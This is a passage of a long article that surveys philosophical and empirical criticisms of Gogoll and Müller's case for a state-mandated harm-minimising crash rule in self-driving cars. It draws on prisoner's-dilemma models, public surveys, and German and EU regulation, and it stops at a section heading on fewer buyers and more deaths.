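# Criticisms of Gogoll and Müller's argument for mandatory ethics settings in self-driving cars

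## The argument for a mandatory ethics setting

A self-driving car will sometimes be in a crash that no braking or steering can prevent. In some of these crashes, called crash dilemmas, the car's last manoeuvre still determines who gets hurt. A car's ethics setting is the rule that fixes in advance whom the car protects in a crash dilemma.

In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, published online in 2016 and in print in 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian F. Müller argue that the state should require every car to use the same ethics setting, one that aims to minimize total harm even if the car's own occupants die. Gogoll works on autonomous driving, game theory and experiments, according to Coursalytics' *Jan Gogoll*. Müller is a political philosopher who became a professor at the University of Graz in 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024).

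Gogoll and Müller argue from self-interest, not from the premise that minimising harm is morally right. They claim that a person who cares only about surviving should want every car, including the one she rides in, to minimise harm.

### Why a car needs a rule before the crash

In Gogoll and Müller's example, a self-driving car in a tunnel cannot stop in time to avoid a bus ahead. It can hit the bus or swerve into another car alongside, endangering the people inside them, or it can swerve into the wall, endangering its own occupants.

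Nobody expects a human driver in this position to act on a moral principle. She has a fraction of a second and a rush of adrenaline, and other people will judge whatever she does as a reflex. A computer does not panic, and it can take far more information into account. It also needs a default reaction, which somebody has to write long before the car enters the tunnel. If the program leaves this case out, the car's ordinary driving code will still determine who gets hit.

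In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) argues that the car cannot simply hand control back to a person, because human reactions are often too slow. Nyholm does not expect better engineering to remove the problem either, because self-driving cars will share the road with unpredictable pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Even on roads without human drivers, the cars will be too heavy and fast to always stop in time. Nyholm compares planning for no crashes at all to sending out the Titanic without lifeboats. Nyholm grants that the best thing to do is often just to brake, so many crashes involve no dilemma, but the argument requires only some crashes to involve one.

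### Who should choose the rule

Gogoll and Müller compare a personal ethics setting (PES), which each user chooses, with a mandatory ethics setting (MES), which the state prescribes for all cars.

Gogoll and Müller treat personal choice as the natural starting point for a liberal society, because people disagree about what the car in the tunnel should do and show no sign of reaching agreement. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, will count the lives at stake. A deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, may refuse to steer into someone who was otherwise safe. Neither the government nor a manufacturer has any obvious moral authority to decide between them. The usual liberal response to such a disagreement is to let each person decide for herself, as with religion.

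An article on the robotics site Robohub makes the same point with a medical analogy. A doctor who overrides a patient's wishes about the end of life wrongs that patient, and a designer who fixes the car's response in the tunnel similarly wrongs the driver, which the article calls "paternalism by design". Other writers also favor letting users choose. Nyholm reports Jason Millar's view that a car should act as a proxy for its user's ethical outlook, and a proposal by Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues for an "ethical knob" that users can turn to their preferred setting.

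Gogoll and Müller say in a note that they are highly sceptical of importing norms from medicine. A patient who refuses treatment mostly bears the consequences herself, while a driver's choice of setting may kill people in the next lane. But their main reply to the case for personal choice is that people who have the choice will use it in a way that leaves all of them worse off. This reply does not dispute the value of autonomy.

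1. Crash dilemmas will occur, and a self-driving car needs a rule for them in advance.
2. If users are free to choose the rule, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and will end up with selfish settings.
3. Informal sanctions cannot get them out of it in a large, anonymous society.
4. So the state should mandate one setting for all cars.
5. Self-interested people who do not know what position they will occupy in a future crash would choose the rule "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

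The fourth step, that the state should mandate an ethics setting, is inferred from the first three, and the fifth specifies which setting it should be.

Gogoll and Müller's case against a personal ethics setting (PES) depends on the second step, which has to show that people free to choose any setting will choose the selfish one. Selfishness therefore cannot be part of the definition of PES. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, which rejects both personal and mandatory settings, uses the same two abbreviations but includes in its definition of PES the assumption that personal settings will be mostly selfish. Nyholm reports another well-known complaint, from Patrick Lin, who called personal settings a "terrible idea" because some users might choose on racist grounds. The problem Gogoll and Müller describe would arise even if no one were racist.

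### Three people in two cars

The tunnel case looks like a trolley problem. In the classic version, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Nyholm describes the problem as explaining why people typically respond so differently when the only way to save the five is to push somebody in front of the trolley.

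Gogoll and Müller think the trolley problem is the wrong model for choosing an ethics setting. The person at the switch acts only once, is in no danger herself, and doesn't have to consider anyone else's decision. For a person choosing a setting, the best choice may depend on what other road users have chosen. Her choice will also govern crash after crash while others adjust to it, and she may be the one the car steers into. A model of her choice therefore has to include strategy, repetition and the chance of being the victim, so Gogoll and Müller turn to game theory.

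In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Here, defecting means choosing the selfish setting, which protects the car's occupants however much it harms others, and cooperating means choosing the harm-minimising setting.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of student slides, outlines Gogoll and Müller's numerical example. Three people are in two cars, one alone and the other two together. The cars are in a crash dilemma, and the occupants of one car will die. Each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats.

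If both cars minimise harm, the person travelling alone always dies, so the expected number of deaths is 1. If both cars are selfish, two people die when the lone person's car decides the outcome and one dies when the shared car does. If each car decides half the time, the expected number of deaths is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. If the three people share the risk equally, each has a 1/3 chance of dying under harm minimisation and a 1/2 chance under general selfishness.

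These figures show that everyone is safer when all the cars minimise harm. They do not yet show a prisoner's dilemma, because they leave out what happens to a person who chooses a different setting from everyone else. The table below adds this for one road user, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna. It is a reconstruction and still assumes that each car's setting decides the outcome half the time.

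| Johanna's risk of death (reconstruction) | The other two minimise harm | The other two are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna is selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The shared car does the same thing under either setting, because protecting its two occupants also minimizes deaths. The outcome therefore depends only on the setting chosen by the person travelling alone.

Suppose first that the other two minimise harm. If Johanna does too, she dies whenever she is alone, which is 1/3 of the time. If she switches to the selfish setting, she is safe in the shared car, because both cars will spare the pair. When she is alone, her own car saves her in the half of cases where it decides the outcome, so her risk falls to 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

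Suppose the other two are selfish and Johanna still minimises harm. When she is alone, she is certain to die, because her own car sacrifices her and the other car protects its pair. When she shares a car, which happens 2/3 of the time, the lone driver's selfish car kills her in half the cases. Her total risk is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the highest in the table. If she also chooses the selfish setting, her risk is 1/2 whether she is alone or shares a car.

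In either column, the selfish setting cuts Johanna's risk by 1/6. The other two can reason the same way, so all three choose the selfish setting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each runs a risk of 1/2 when each could have run a risk of 1/3.

Johanna's selfish setting benefits her only when she is alone and her car decides, and in each of those cases two people die in her place. It lowers her own risk of death by 1/6 and raises the risk of each of the others by 1/6. The expected number of deaths therefore rises by 1/6 with one selfish setting, and from 1 to 1.5 with three.

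The result depends on the cars carrying different numbers of people. With one person in each car, exactly one person would die under either rule, so nobody would gain from agreeing on one. Where the numbers differ, harm minimisation always sacrifices the person travelling alone. In a note, Gogoll and Müller ask whether a mandatory setting would therefore push people to share cars to avoid being the target, and remark that more sharing would be good for the environment. They also consider whether people would pay others to ride with them, but think this highly unlikely to matter much.

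### From the dilemma to a rule for everyone

The table counts only Johanna's own risk of death, but many people care about more than their own survival. Gogoll and Müller allow for this by imagining a population of both moral and selfish people. The moral people are willing to die for the greater number so long as others would do the same for them. As Bracanović summarises the argument, they will eventually realise that the selfish are taking advantage of them and switch to selfish settings. In the end, "nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves" and more people die on the roads. This prediction depends on there being few people who would minimise harm whatever others did, since they would never switch. Survey evidence on what people would choose is mixed, although Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), found a preference for riding in self-protective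 cars even among people who approve of harm-minimising ones.

Gogoll and Müller argue that reputation and repeated dealings cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma over ethics settings in a large, anonymous society. In a village where everyone knows everyone, people can escape such dilemmas without the state. Someone who takes without giving soon gets a bad reputation, and the neighbours she will need again can refuse to deal with her. But a car owner chooses her ethics setting in private, and the people she may one day crash into are strangers who cannot know what she chose. By the time they find out, it is too late to shame her into choosing differently.

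Gogoll and Müller doubt that manufacturers could agree on a common standard and keep to it, even though there are far fewer manufacturers than buyers. Carmakers are spread around the world, they argue, which makes an industry-wide standard hard to achieve, and a standard that customers do not want is even harder to maintain. If buyers prefer cars that protect them, each manufacturer has a reason to offer one, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma too.

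That leaves government, which Gogoll and Müller call the classical solution to collective action problems. They suggest that the easiest method would be a new industry standard that binds manufacturers directly, so that drivers would have no setting to change.

But a mandate alone does not make anyone safer. A state that required the selfish setting in every car would also be imposing an MES, and in the three-person example everyone's risk would stay at 1/2, the same as if a coin toss decided which car to spare. So Gogoll and Müller need a further argument about which rule to impose, and the one they give is contractarian: it justifies a rule by showing that self-interested people would agree to it. (Nyholm files it under the neighbouring label "contractualist", but describes the same reasoning.)

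Gogoll and Müller ask what rule a person would want for all cars if she did not know where she would be in a future crash. She might be alone or with others, in the car that swerves or in the one that it hits. They have her treat every position as equally likely, an assumption that critics dispute. Given that assumption, her own risk of death is the expected number of deaths divided by the number of people involved, so the rule that minimises total expected deaths also minimises her risk. In the three-person example, a rule that always spared the person alone would give her a risk of 2/3, a coin toss would give her 1/2, and harm minimisation would give her 1/3. She therefore chooses harm minimisation, as does everyone else who reasons as she does, whether or not they are utilitarians.

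Gogoll and Müller hope this argument avoids the moral disagreement that made personal choice attractive. Utilitarians and deontologists don't have to resolve their dispute, because the argument relies only on the interest both have in staying alive.

The maxim they arrive at is still far from specific enough for an engineer to use. Gogoll and Müller acknowledge that it leaves open how to weigh lives, such as whether age should count. It also leaves open whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians or only people in motor vehicles. In the three-person example, everyone is in a car and can choose a setting, but a pedestrian has no setting and so has nothing to give up in return for the others' restraint.

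## Whether crash dilemmas and the prisoner's dilemma fit real traffic

Gogoll and Müller's argument works only if real traffic produces crash dilemmas and the people who choose settings are in a prisoner's dilemma. The doubts about crash dilemmas come mostly from writers addressing the wider debate about trolley cases, who mention Gogoll and Müller in passing or not at all.

### Trolley cases and real crashes

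Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe three differences between trolley cases and the programming of cars for crashes. First, the person at the trolley switch decides alone and on the spot, and may consider little more than how many people stand on each track, whereas engineers, lawyers, carmakers and citizens have to decide on crash rules together, in advance, and may consider anything relevant. Second, trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, which is among the first things people ask about after a real crash. Third, the outcome of each choice is certain in a trolley case but not in a real crash.

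In their own example, a heavy truck veers towards a car with five passengers, and the car can avoid it only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The example assumes that either the five passengers or the pedestrian will certainly die. In real traffic, the car's software can only estimate the truck's weight and the road's grip, the truck driver may brake half a second before impact, and the pedestrian may step aside. Many people who would refuse to save the five if it meant certain death for the pedestrian might accept a 1% chance of killing him.

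Nyholm and Smids cite Gogoll and Müller as allies. A footnote credits them with further differences, including that programmers can revise a crash rule over time. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, list Gogoll and Müller among authors who resort to trolley cases. That description is odd, because Gogoll and Müller reject the trolley problem as a model. The point about certainty still applies to them, because in their three-person example everyone in one car dies and everyone in the other lives.

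The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich questions whether crash dilemmas can happen, because a car that cannot avoid a crash may also be unable to control whom it hits. If a system failure causes the crash, the car has probably lost its steering too. If the car is working and moving slowly, it can steer, but its passengers would survive hitting a wall at a speed that might kill a pedestrian, so the harms on the two sides are unequal. At a speed that would kill the passengers, there may be no time to steer. Himmelreich offers this only as a worry, because it depends on engineering facts that a philosopher cannot settle. He cites Gogoll and Müller but does not discuss their prisoner's dilemma.

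Himmelreich would rather study mundane driving, and Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues quote his examples: approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility, turning left across oncoming traffic, and getting through a busy intersection. One person who takes crosswalks a little too fast hardly changes the number of road deaths, but the same habit in software affects every crosswalk crossed by every car that uses it.

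The most recent objection comes from an engineer's point of view. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book on self-driving cars and moral dilemmas and complains that it has no engineer in it. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. The article never mentions Gogoll and Müller, but its point that current systems cannot always determine how many people are involved in a crash bears directly on their argument. In the three-person example, a harm-minimising car has to identify which car holds two people.

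Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default and not swerve. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, already comes close to this. It permits a swerve only on three conditions:

- The swerve is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

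In Gogoll and Müller's tunnel, these conditions seem to rule out hitting either the car alongside or the wall, so the self-driving car would have to brake and hit the bus.

These objections don't remove the need for a rule. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that with millions of self-driving cars on the road, even very unlikely situations will occur, and the software must cover them whether they occur or not. "Always brake in lane" is itself a rule about who bears the harm. If the state requires it of every car, it is a mandatory ethics setting, though not the one Gogoll and Müller want.

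But the reply about rare cases shows only that some rule is needed. It does not show that people free to choose their own rule would end up in a prisoner's dilemma, and it limits the problem to a few unusual crashes. Both points look different when the choice is about risk.

### Sharing out the remaining risk

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) observe in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that everyone agrees self-driving cars ought to save lives. But two cars can save the same number of lives and still differ in who dies. Two carmakers could, for example, each sell cars that prevent 80% of road deaths. The remaining deaths might be split equally between passengers and people outside the car for one maker, while for the other, nine people outside die for every passenger.

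This can happen without any car facing a trolley case. The difference could come from thousands of small habits, such as how much room a car leaves a cyclist or how early it slows for someone standing at the kerb. On this view, a selfish setting is a style of driving that moves risk from passengers to others. Hölzer similarly argues that a system that reduces the total number of crashes may still shift danger from the people in cars to the people around them.

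Some more invented figures help show whether people who chose their own driving style would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose human drivers would have killed 1,000 people, so either maker's cars would kill 200 if everyone used them. Suppose also that everybody spends the same amount of time in cars and on foot. A buyer's own car then determines her risk as a passenger, and other people's cars determine her risk as a pedestrian. The table gives her total risk, on a scale where 200 is her risk if everyone buys the first maker's car.

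| Her risk (illustration) | Others buy the even-handed car | Others buy the protective car | Others buy a protective car that costs extra lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the even-handed car | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 + 180 = 280 | 100 + 220 = 320 |
| She buys the same protective car | 20 + 100 = 120 | 20 + 180 = 200 | 20 + 220 = 240 |

She does better with the protective car whatever the others buy. But if everybody buys the second maker's car, everybody's risk is 200, the same as when everybody bought the first maker's. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because their choices haven't left them all worse off. People who walk or cycle more than they ride do lose, but their complaint is about fairness.

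The only change in the last column is that the protective car kills 120 more people outside it, rather than 80 more, while still saving 80 passengers. Each buyer still does better by choosing that car, but when everyone does, 240 people die instead of 200, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma without a trolley case.

So the collective-action problem survives the realism objection if protecting passengers kills more people outside the car than it saves inside. There is some reason to expect this, because seat belts and a steel body protect passengers, while pedestrians have no such protection. In Himmelreich's slow crash, a car that always favours its passengers would kill a pedestrian to spare them an injury. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car could avoid a motorcyclist by swerving into a wall, and its passenger is more likely to survive the swerve than the motorcyclist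 is to survive being hit. But the number of extra deaths protective driving would cause across ordinary traffic is an empirical question, which the two-maker example cannot answer because it holds the total fixed.

### Who the players are

In both the three-person example and the table above, people choose a setting for their own car, but pedestrians have no setting to choose.

Many passengers may not have a choice either. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in some American cities, forbids riders to sit in the driver's seat or touch the controls, according to an article quoted in *Can a passenger stop a self-driving car?* (2024). A company that does not let riders touch the steering wheel is unlikely to let them pick a crash rule. If most self-driving cars are taxis, a few companies will make the choice, and a company is not in Johanna's position.

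In a crash, a company risks paying damages and losing customers, whereas a passenger risks death. Himmelreich notes that American courts base damages partly on the income lost by a victim's dependents, which gives a company a reason to have its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Such a setting is neither selfish nor harm-minimising in Gogoll and Müller's sense, and their game does not include it as an option.

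A company also owns many cars. If both cars in the three-person example belong to one company that wants to lose as few customers as possible, it will spare the pair and sacrifice the person alone, as harm minimisation requires. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) considers this possibility for a policy of protecting passengers in Mercedes cars. If the policy governed the fleet jointly, Mercedes cars might sacrifice one Mercedes passenger to save two in another Mercedes, although the paper takes the policy to cover each car separately. With fleet-wide rules, the prisoner's dilemma would arise only between cars from different companies, and less often as one company's share of the traffic grew. Pedestrians would not benefit, because they are not customers of any of the companies.

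Finally, the public can find out what a company has decided, while a car owner's choice is private. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes representative, told an interviewer at the Paris auto show that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. Nyholm recounts the outcry that followed and von Hugo's retraction, in which he said that his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had not decided. Nyholm suggests that the outraged people may not have pictured themselves as Mercedes buyers.

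The episode shows that public anger can affect a company in a way that it could never affect Johanna. It is weak evidence that anger changes software, because Mercedes withdrew only a statement. It also does not refute Gogoll and Müller's footnote, which gives two reasons why carmakers are unlikely to agree on a standard. One reason, that makers are scattered around the world, matters less if a few taxi companies dominate each city. The other, that a standard cannot last if customers dislike it, still holds wherever passengers can switch to a company that promises to protect them.

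Another argument for a common rule does not depend on who the players are or what they want. Nyholm and Smids remark that cars with different crash rules would be harder to coordinate, which would make traffic less safe. If a car's software can predict what the car alongside will do, both can avoid swerving into the same gap. This argument supports having a common rule, but it does not favour harm minimisation over any other.

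### When people mind taking advantage of others

In the two-by-two table in the previous section, the selfish setting always lowers Johanna's risk of death by 1/6. But if the other two have chosen harm minimisation, she gets this advantage by exploiting people who are taking a risk for her sake, and she may mind that.

Suppose she minds it as much as an extra 1/4 risk of death, half as much if only one of the others minimises harm, and not at all if neither does. The 1/4 and the halving are illustrative assumptions.

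| Johanna's risk plus her reluctance (illustration) | Both others minimise harm | One of them does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises harm | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Johanna is selfish | 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 | 1/3 + 1/8 = 11/24 | 1/2 |

Johanna now prefers harm minimisation if both of the others choose it, because 1/3 is less than 5/12. If neither does, she still prefers the selfish setting. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if she can count on the others to do so. It has two stable outcomes, one in which all three minimise harm and one in which all three are selfish. Any reluctance greater than 1/6 produces this result.

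Gogoll and Müller's own account is close to this, since the moral people in their mixed population cooperate only if others do, as in an assurance game. Gogoll and Müller expect these people to stop cooperating because some of the population is selfish, and the middle column shows how that could happen. If one member of the group is a committed egoist, Johanna does slightly better by switching (11/24 against 1/2). The third person reasons the same way, so no one is left minimising harm.

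A stronger reluctance prevents this collapse. If Johanna minds exploiting two people by more than 1/3, she minds exploiting one by more than 1/6, and she keeps the harm-minimising setting even with an egoist in the group. Whether selfish users crowd out moral ones therefore depends on how many selfish users there are and how strongly the others object to exploiting people, and the structure of the game determines neither.

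Crash dilemmas are also rare, and the selfish setting reduces Johanna's risk of death by 1/6 only once she is in one. If her lifetime chance of that were one in 100,000, the setting would lower her overall risk of death by one in 600,000. She might well give up such a small advantage to avoid being someone who had chosen the selfish setting. But if her reluctance to choose it shrinks in proportion to the chance that anyone gets hurt, rarity makes no difference.

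In an assurance game, a mandate could still help by giving each person confidence that the others will cooperate. But compulsion would no longer be the only solution. A harm-minimising default might give people the same confidence if they knew that most others kept it.

### What people have said they would choose

The best-known evidence on these preferences is more than a decade old. Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of American residents, with 182 to 451 participants each. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

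Participants approved of harm-minimising cars in principle. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many people would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

Participants were, however, reluctant to buy a harm-minimising car themselves. When they imagined riding with a family member, they put their likelihood of buying one at a median of 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Participants in another survey divided 100 points among several crash rules. A rule that killed the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy.

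Respondents did not want the government to settle the matter either. Even in the scenario most favourable to regulation, average support fell below the midpoint of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 48. The median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one legally required to minimise harm, so regulation could also affect how fast people adopt the technology.

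Participants wanted something different for others than for themselves. This fits a prisoner's dilemma well, because anyone in one would like the others to cooperate while she defects. The attitudes therefore need not be inconsistent, although Nyholm calls them inconsistent or paradoxical.

Participants' opposition to regulation fits the prisoner's dilemma less well. A person in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds everybody, because it lowers her own risk. One explanation is that the proposed rule did not bind everybody, since participants could go on driving ordinary cars. Another is that the scenarios set passengers against pedestrians, so a participant who pictured herself only in the car would see the rule as reducing her protection without any benefit in return.

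The surveys also did not ask what people would choose if they knew that most others had chosen harm minimisation. Only that answer can distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. Nyholm adds that the public had almost no experience of self-driving cars and that its attitudes would probably change. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that the purchase gap might not last.

Gogoll and Müller cited a 2015 preprint of this research, which found that participants were "generally comfortable with utilitarian autonomous cars", as evidence that society would accept harm minimisation. The philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, who reject Gogoll and Müller's contractarian argument, object that the preprint qualifies this finding by reporting a "self-preserving bias", and that the expanded study found most people opposed to a mandate.

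The complaint is fair, though Gogoll and Müller had already conceded in a note that the data support them only weakly. Their reason, which differs from Hübner and White's, was that a person can think an action right without wanting a law that requires it. The self-preserving bias counts against the claim that people would welcome a harm-minimising mandate, but it supports the claim that people free to choose would pick selfish settings.

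For the experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, Celso de Melo and colleagues modelled the choice as a social dilemma of the prisoner's dilemma type and varied how likely the driver and the pedestrians were to be injured. Varying the risk brings in the uncertainty that Nyholm and Smids found missing from trolley cases, although no participant was risking her own life.

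## Whether the state may impose one setting, and at what cost

Even if Gogoll and Müller are right that free choice would leave everyone worse off, it doesn't follow that the state may take that choice away. Bracanović objects that a mandate would replace a person's own moral decision with the state's when lives are at stake, which is when the person's capacity to decide may matter most.

### Decisions made in advance by someone else

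Bracanović calls such a decision "heteronomous", meaning that it comes from outside the person. Bracanović even doubts that "ethics setting" is the right name for a rule that the state would both prescribe and enforce. On this view, obeying an enforced norm is no more a moral decision than obeying any other law.

The objection draws on the 2017 report *Automated and Connected Driving* by the German Ethics Commission, a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives appointed by the federal transport minister. In the Commission's example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing. A human driver would decide for herself whether to go over the cliff or carry on towards the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer has already made that decision. Even if the decision is correct, someone else has made it for her, and the Commission sees a danger of the state "acting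 in a very paternalistic manner" by prescribing the correct course.

Bracanović cites this passage against mandatory settings in particular, but the Commission's worry about heteronomy covers any decision programmed in advance, including one a carmaker makes without state involvement. The worry also applies to Bracanović's own proposal that cars have no ethics setting, because that gives the person in the car nothing to decide either.

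Drivers also have little choice to lose, because a human driver in a crash dilemma acts on reflex. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, compare ethics settings to ultrasound scans in pregnancy, which present parents with decisions that nobody faced before. A mandate would therefore withhold a new freedom rather than remove an existing one. That makes the loss smaller but doesn't fully answer the objection, because parents would have good reason to complain if the state made every decision that followed a scan.

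### Protecting other people

The main purpose of a mandate is to protect other people, whereas paternalism means overriding a person's choice for her own good. In the three-person example, Johanna's selfish setting makes her safer by putting the other two in greater danger. A state that forbids the setting protects them from her, much as it does with a speed limit. John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good never justifies coercing her, but he accepted coercion to prevent harm to others.

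Johanna benefits too, because the rule also binds the other two. The Ethics Commission considers a similar argument. It says that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk equally, because the rule would then have been in the victims' interest before anyone knew who they were. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But the Commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

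This reply works for people whose aim, like Johanna's, is to stay alive. It works less well for someone who rejects harm minimisation on moral grounds. A woman might think it wrong to steer a car into anybody who was otherwise safe, and might accept a higher risk of death to avoid owning a car that did so. Her choice still affects other people, because her car might stay in its lane and kill two people when it could have swerved and killed one. So overruling her isn't paternalist. But the mandate makes her take part in what she considers wrongful killing, and telling her that she is safer as a result doesn't answer that objection.

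The reply fails completely for people who want to take more of the danger on themselves. Suppose a couple would rather have their car hit a wall than a pedestrian, even if the wall would kill them both. Harm minimisation tells the car to hit the pedestrian, because that kills one person instead of two. The state can't forbid the couple's setting in order to protect people outside the car, who would be safer with it. If it forbids the setting for the couple's own sake, that is paternalism in the ordinary sense. (A child in the back seat would change the case, since the child has not agreed to anything.)

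The prisoner's dilemma gives no reason to stop the couple either, because they are not defecting. It supports only a limit on how far a car may favour its occupants, whereas Gogoll and Müller want a single setting for all cars. Nyholm and Smids remark that uniform cars are easier to coordinate. This may partly support a single setting, but the benefit would have to outweigh the couple's objection.

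### Letting users choose within limits

Millar, who sees the car as its user's moral proxy, and other defenders of personal settings want users to have much more freedom than Gogoll and Müller would allow. The ethical knob proposed by Contissa and colleagues would let users choose a setting on a range from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. Gogoll and Müller would in effect fix the knob at impartial.

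Soltanzadeh and colleagues add two arguments. The first is about resilience, by which they mean a system's ability to keep its essential features when part of it fails. A crash is a failure of the road network, and people have to decide which values the network should protect when one happens. They count autonomy among these values, so they think a user-controlled setting protects autonomy even in a crash.

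This counts only the user's autonomy. Soltanzadeh and colleagues say that people's autonomy is compromised when they cannot make decisions that affect their lives, but that is also true of a pedestrian hit because of a stranger's setting. Gogoll and Müller's doubt about the medical analogy applies here too. Vaccination, the Commission's example, is a closer parallel than refusing treatment, because one person's choice changes other people's risk.

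Their second argument concerns the responsibility gap, which arises when a harm was controllable but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. They give the example of a society that reasonably decides not to require lightning rods because storms are rare. Lightning then kills people in a building where a rod would have saved them, yet neither the builder nor the lawmakers did anything wrong. Self-driving cars could cause such deaths if nobody had to consider how they crash. With customisable settings, manufacturers would be responsible for providing the options and users for what they chose.

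A mandatory setting could also close the responsibility gap, by making the legislature responsible for the rule and the manufacturer responsible for following it. The responsibility gap is therefore a reason to have some ethics setting rather than none, but it gives little reason to prefer a personal one.

Soltanzadeh and colleagues accept some limits on users' freedom and would have regulators ban settings that discriminate by race or gender, which would answer Lin's worry. They compare the ban to compulsory seat belts and argue that the duty not to facilitate harm to others outweighs the duty to respect users' autonomy. But if it does, it is hard to see why regulators should allow the selfish setting, which discriminates against nobody in particular but also exposes others to a risk of death for the user's benefit.

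Nyholm suggests letting users choose their settings within limits. This avoids Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma only if the limits exclude the selfish setting. The couple who would rather hit the wall could then choose to do so, and perhaps the woman who won't swerve into anyone could have her choice too, but Johanna couldn't shift her risk onto others. More people would die than under universal harm minimisation, but fewer people would have to own a car that acts against their conscience.

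### Whether a vote would make the mandate legitimate

Bracanović considers the reply that citizens might vote to give up some autonomy in exchange for safer roads, and answers that a majority can be wrong. A referendum on abortion, euthanasia or capital punishment does not settle whether the practice is right, and Bracanović expects a harm-minimising mandate to divide the public in the same way.

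This is true, but a vote can give a state the authority to enforce a rule without proving the rule morally correct. States legislate on abortion and euthanasia although their citizens disagree, and they can hardly avoid doing so, because having no law is also a policy. Likewise, a state that lets users choose their crash settings has decided to let them expose others to the results. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) similarly argues that the ethics of self-driving cars is about decisions people make together, which neither moral theories nor surveys can settle on their own.

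Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, defend a role for public opinion against the philosopher John Harris, who had also objected that majorities are not necessarily right. They do not discuss Bracanović. They reply to Harris that individuals, including moral philosophers, are not necessarily right either, and that research has not shown philosophers' intuitions to be more reliable than other people's. They think lawmakers may draw on public preferences as long as the law respects constitutional rights. They also see a danger in votes that target a group, as when a mostly elderly population votes on whether cars should spare the old or the young.

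A harm-minimising rule doesn't single out a group in that way, though it does disadvantage people who usually travel alone. The woman who objects on moral grounds poses a harder problem. A fair vote gives her a reason to obey the law even though she lost, but no reason to think the law is right. And if sacrificing one person for several violates a basic right, the majority had no authority to permit it.

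It is also uncertain how people would vote. Paulo and colleagues describe two studies by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray. In the first, with 2,352 British and American participants, 99.6% preferred cars that save more lives over cars that save fewer. When participants could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally, support for saving more lives fell to 60.0%. But the equality option was the only one that did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. Paulo and colleagues report that in the second study, which corrected the wording, 81.6% of 843 Americans preferred saving more lives and 17.9% preferred equal treatment.

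Hölzer found the same figures in a later book by Paulo and Kirchmair and thinks they have been reversed, so that 81.6% wanted equal treatment. The other results give some reason to doubt this. The new wording reduced support for equality from 77.3% to 61.1% when the choice was between sparing the young and the old, and it would be odd if the same change had raised support from 39.7% to 81.6% when the choice was about how many people to spare. But if Hölzer is right, most of these participants rejected the rule that Gogoll and Müller want to make compulsory.

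German lawmakers have decided part of the question. As Hölzer summarises it, the 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving has three requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system:

- It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- It must give human life priority over other interests, such as property.
- If harm to human life is unavoidable, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

The third requirement rules out the bigoted settings that worry Lin. A 2022 decree also forbids the selfish setting by adding that a car must not put its occupants' protection ahead of that of people outside it. The European Union adopted a similar rule the same year, which forbids the selfish setting in fully automated vehicles.

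The Act does not specify whether a car may kill one person to save several. The Ethics Commission had wanted to prohibit "offsetting" victims against one another, but the legislature neither adopted the prohibition nor required cars to save the greater number. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) therefore describes the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The result resembles a mandate with limits, except that the choice within those limits belongs mainly to carmakers, not users.

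### Fewer buyers and more deaths

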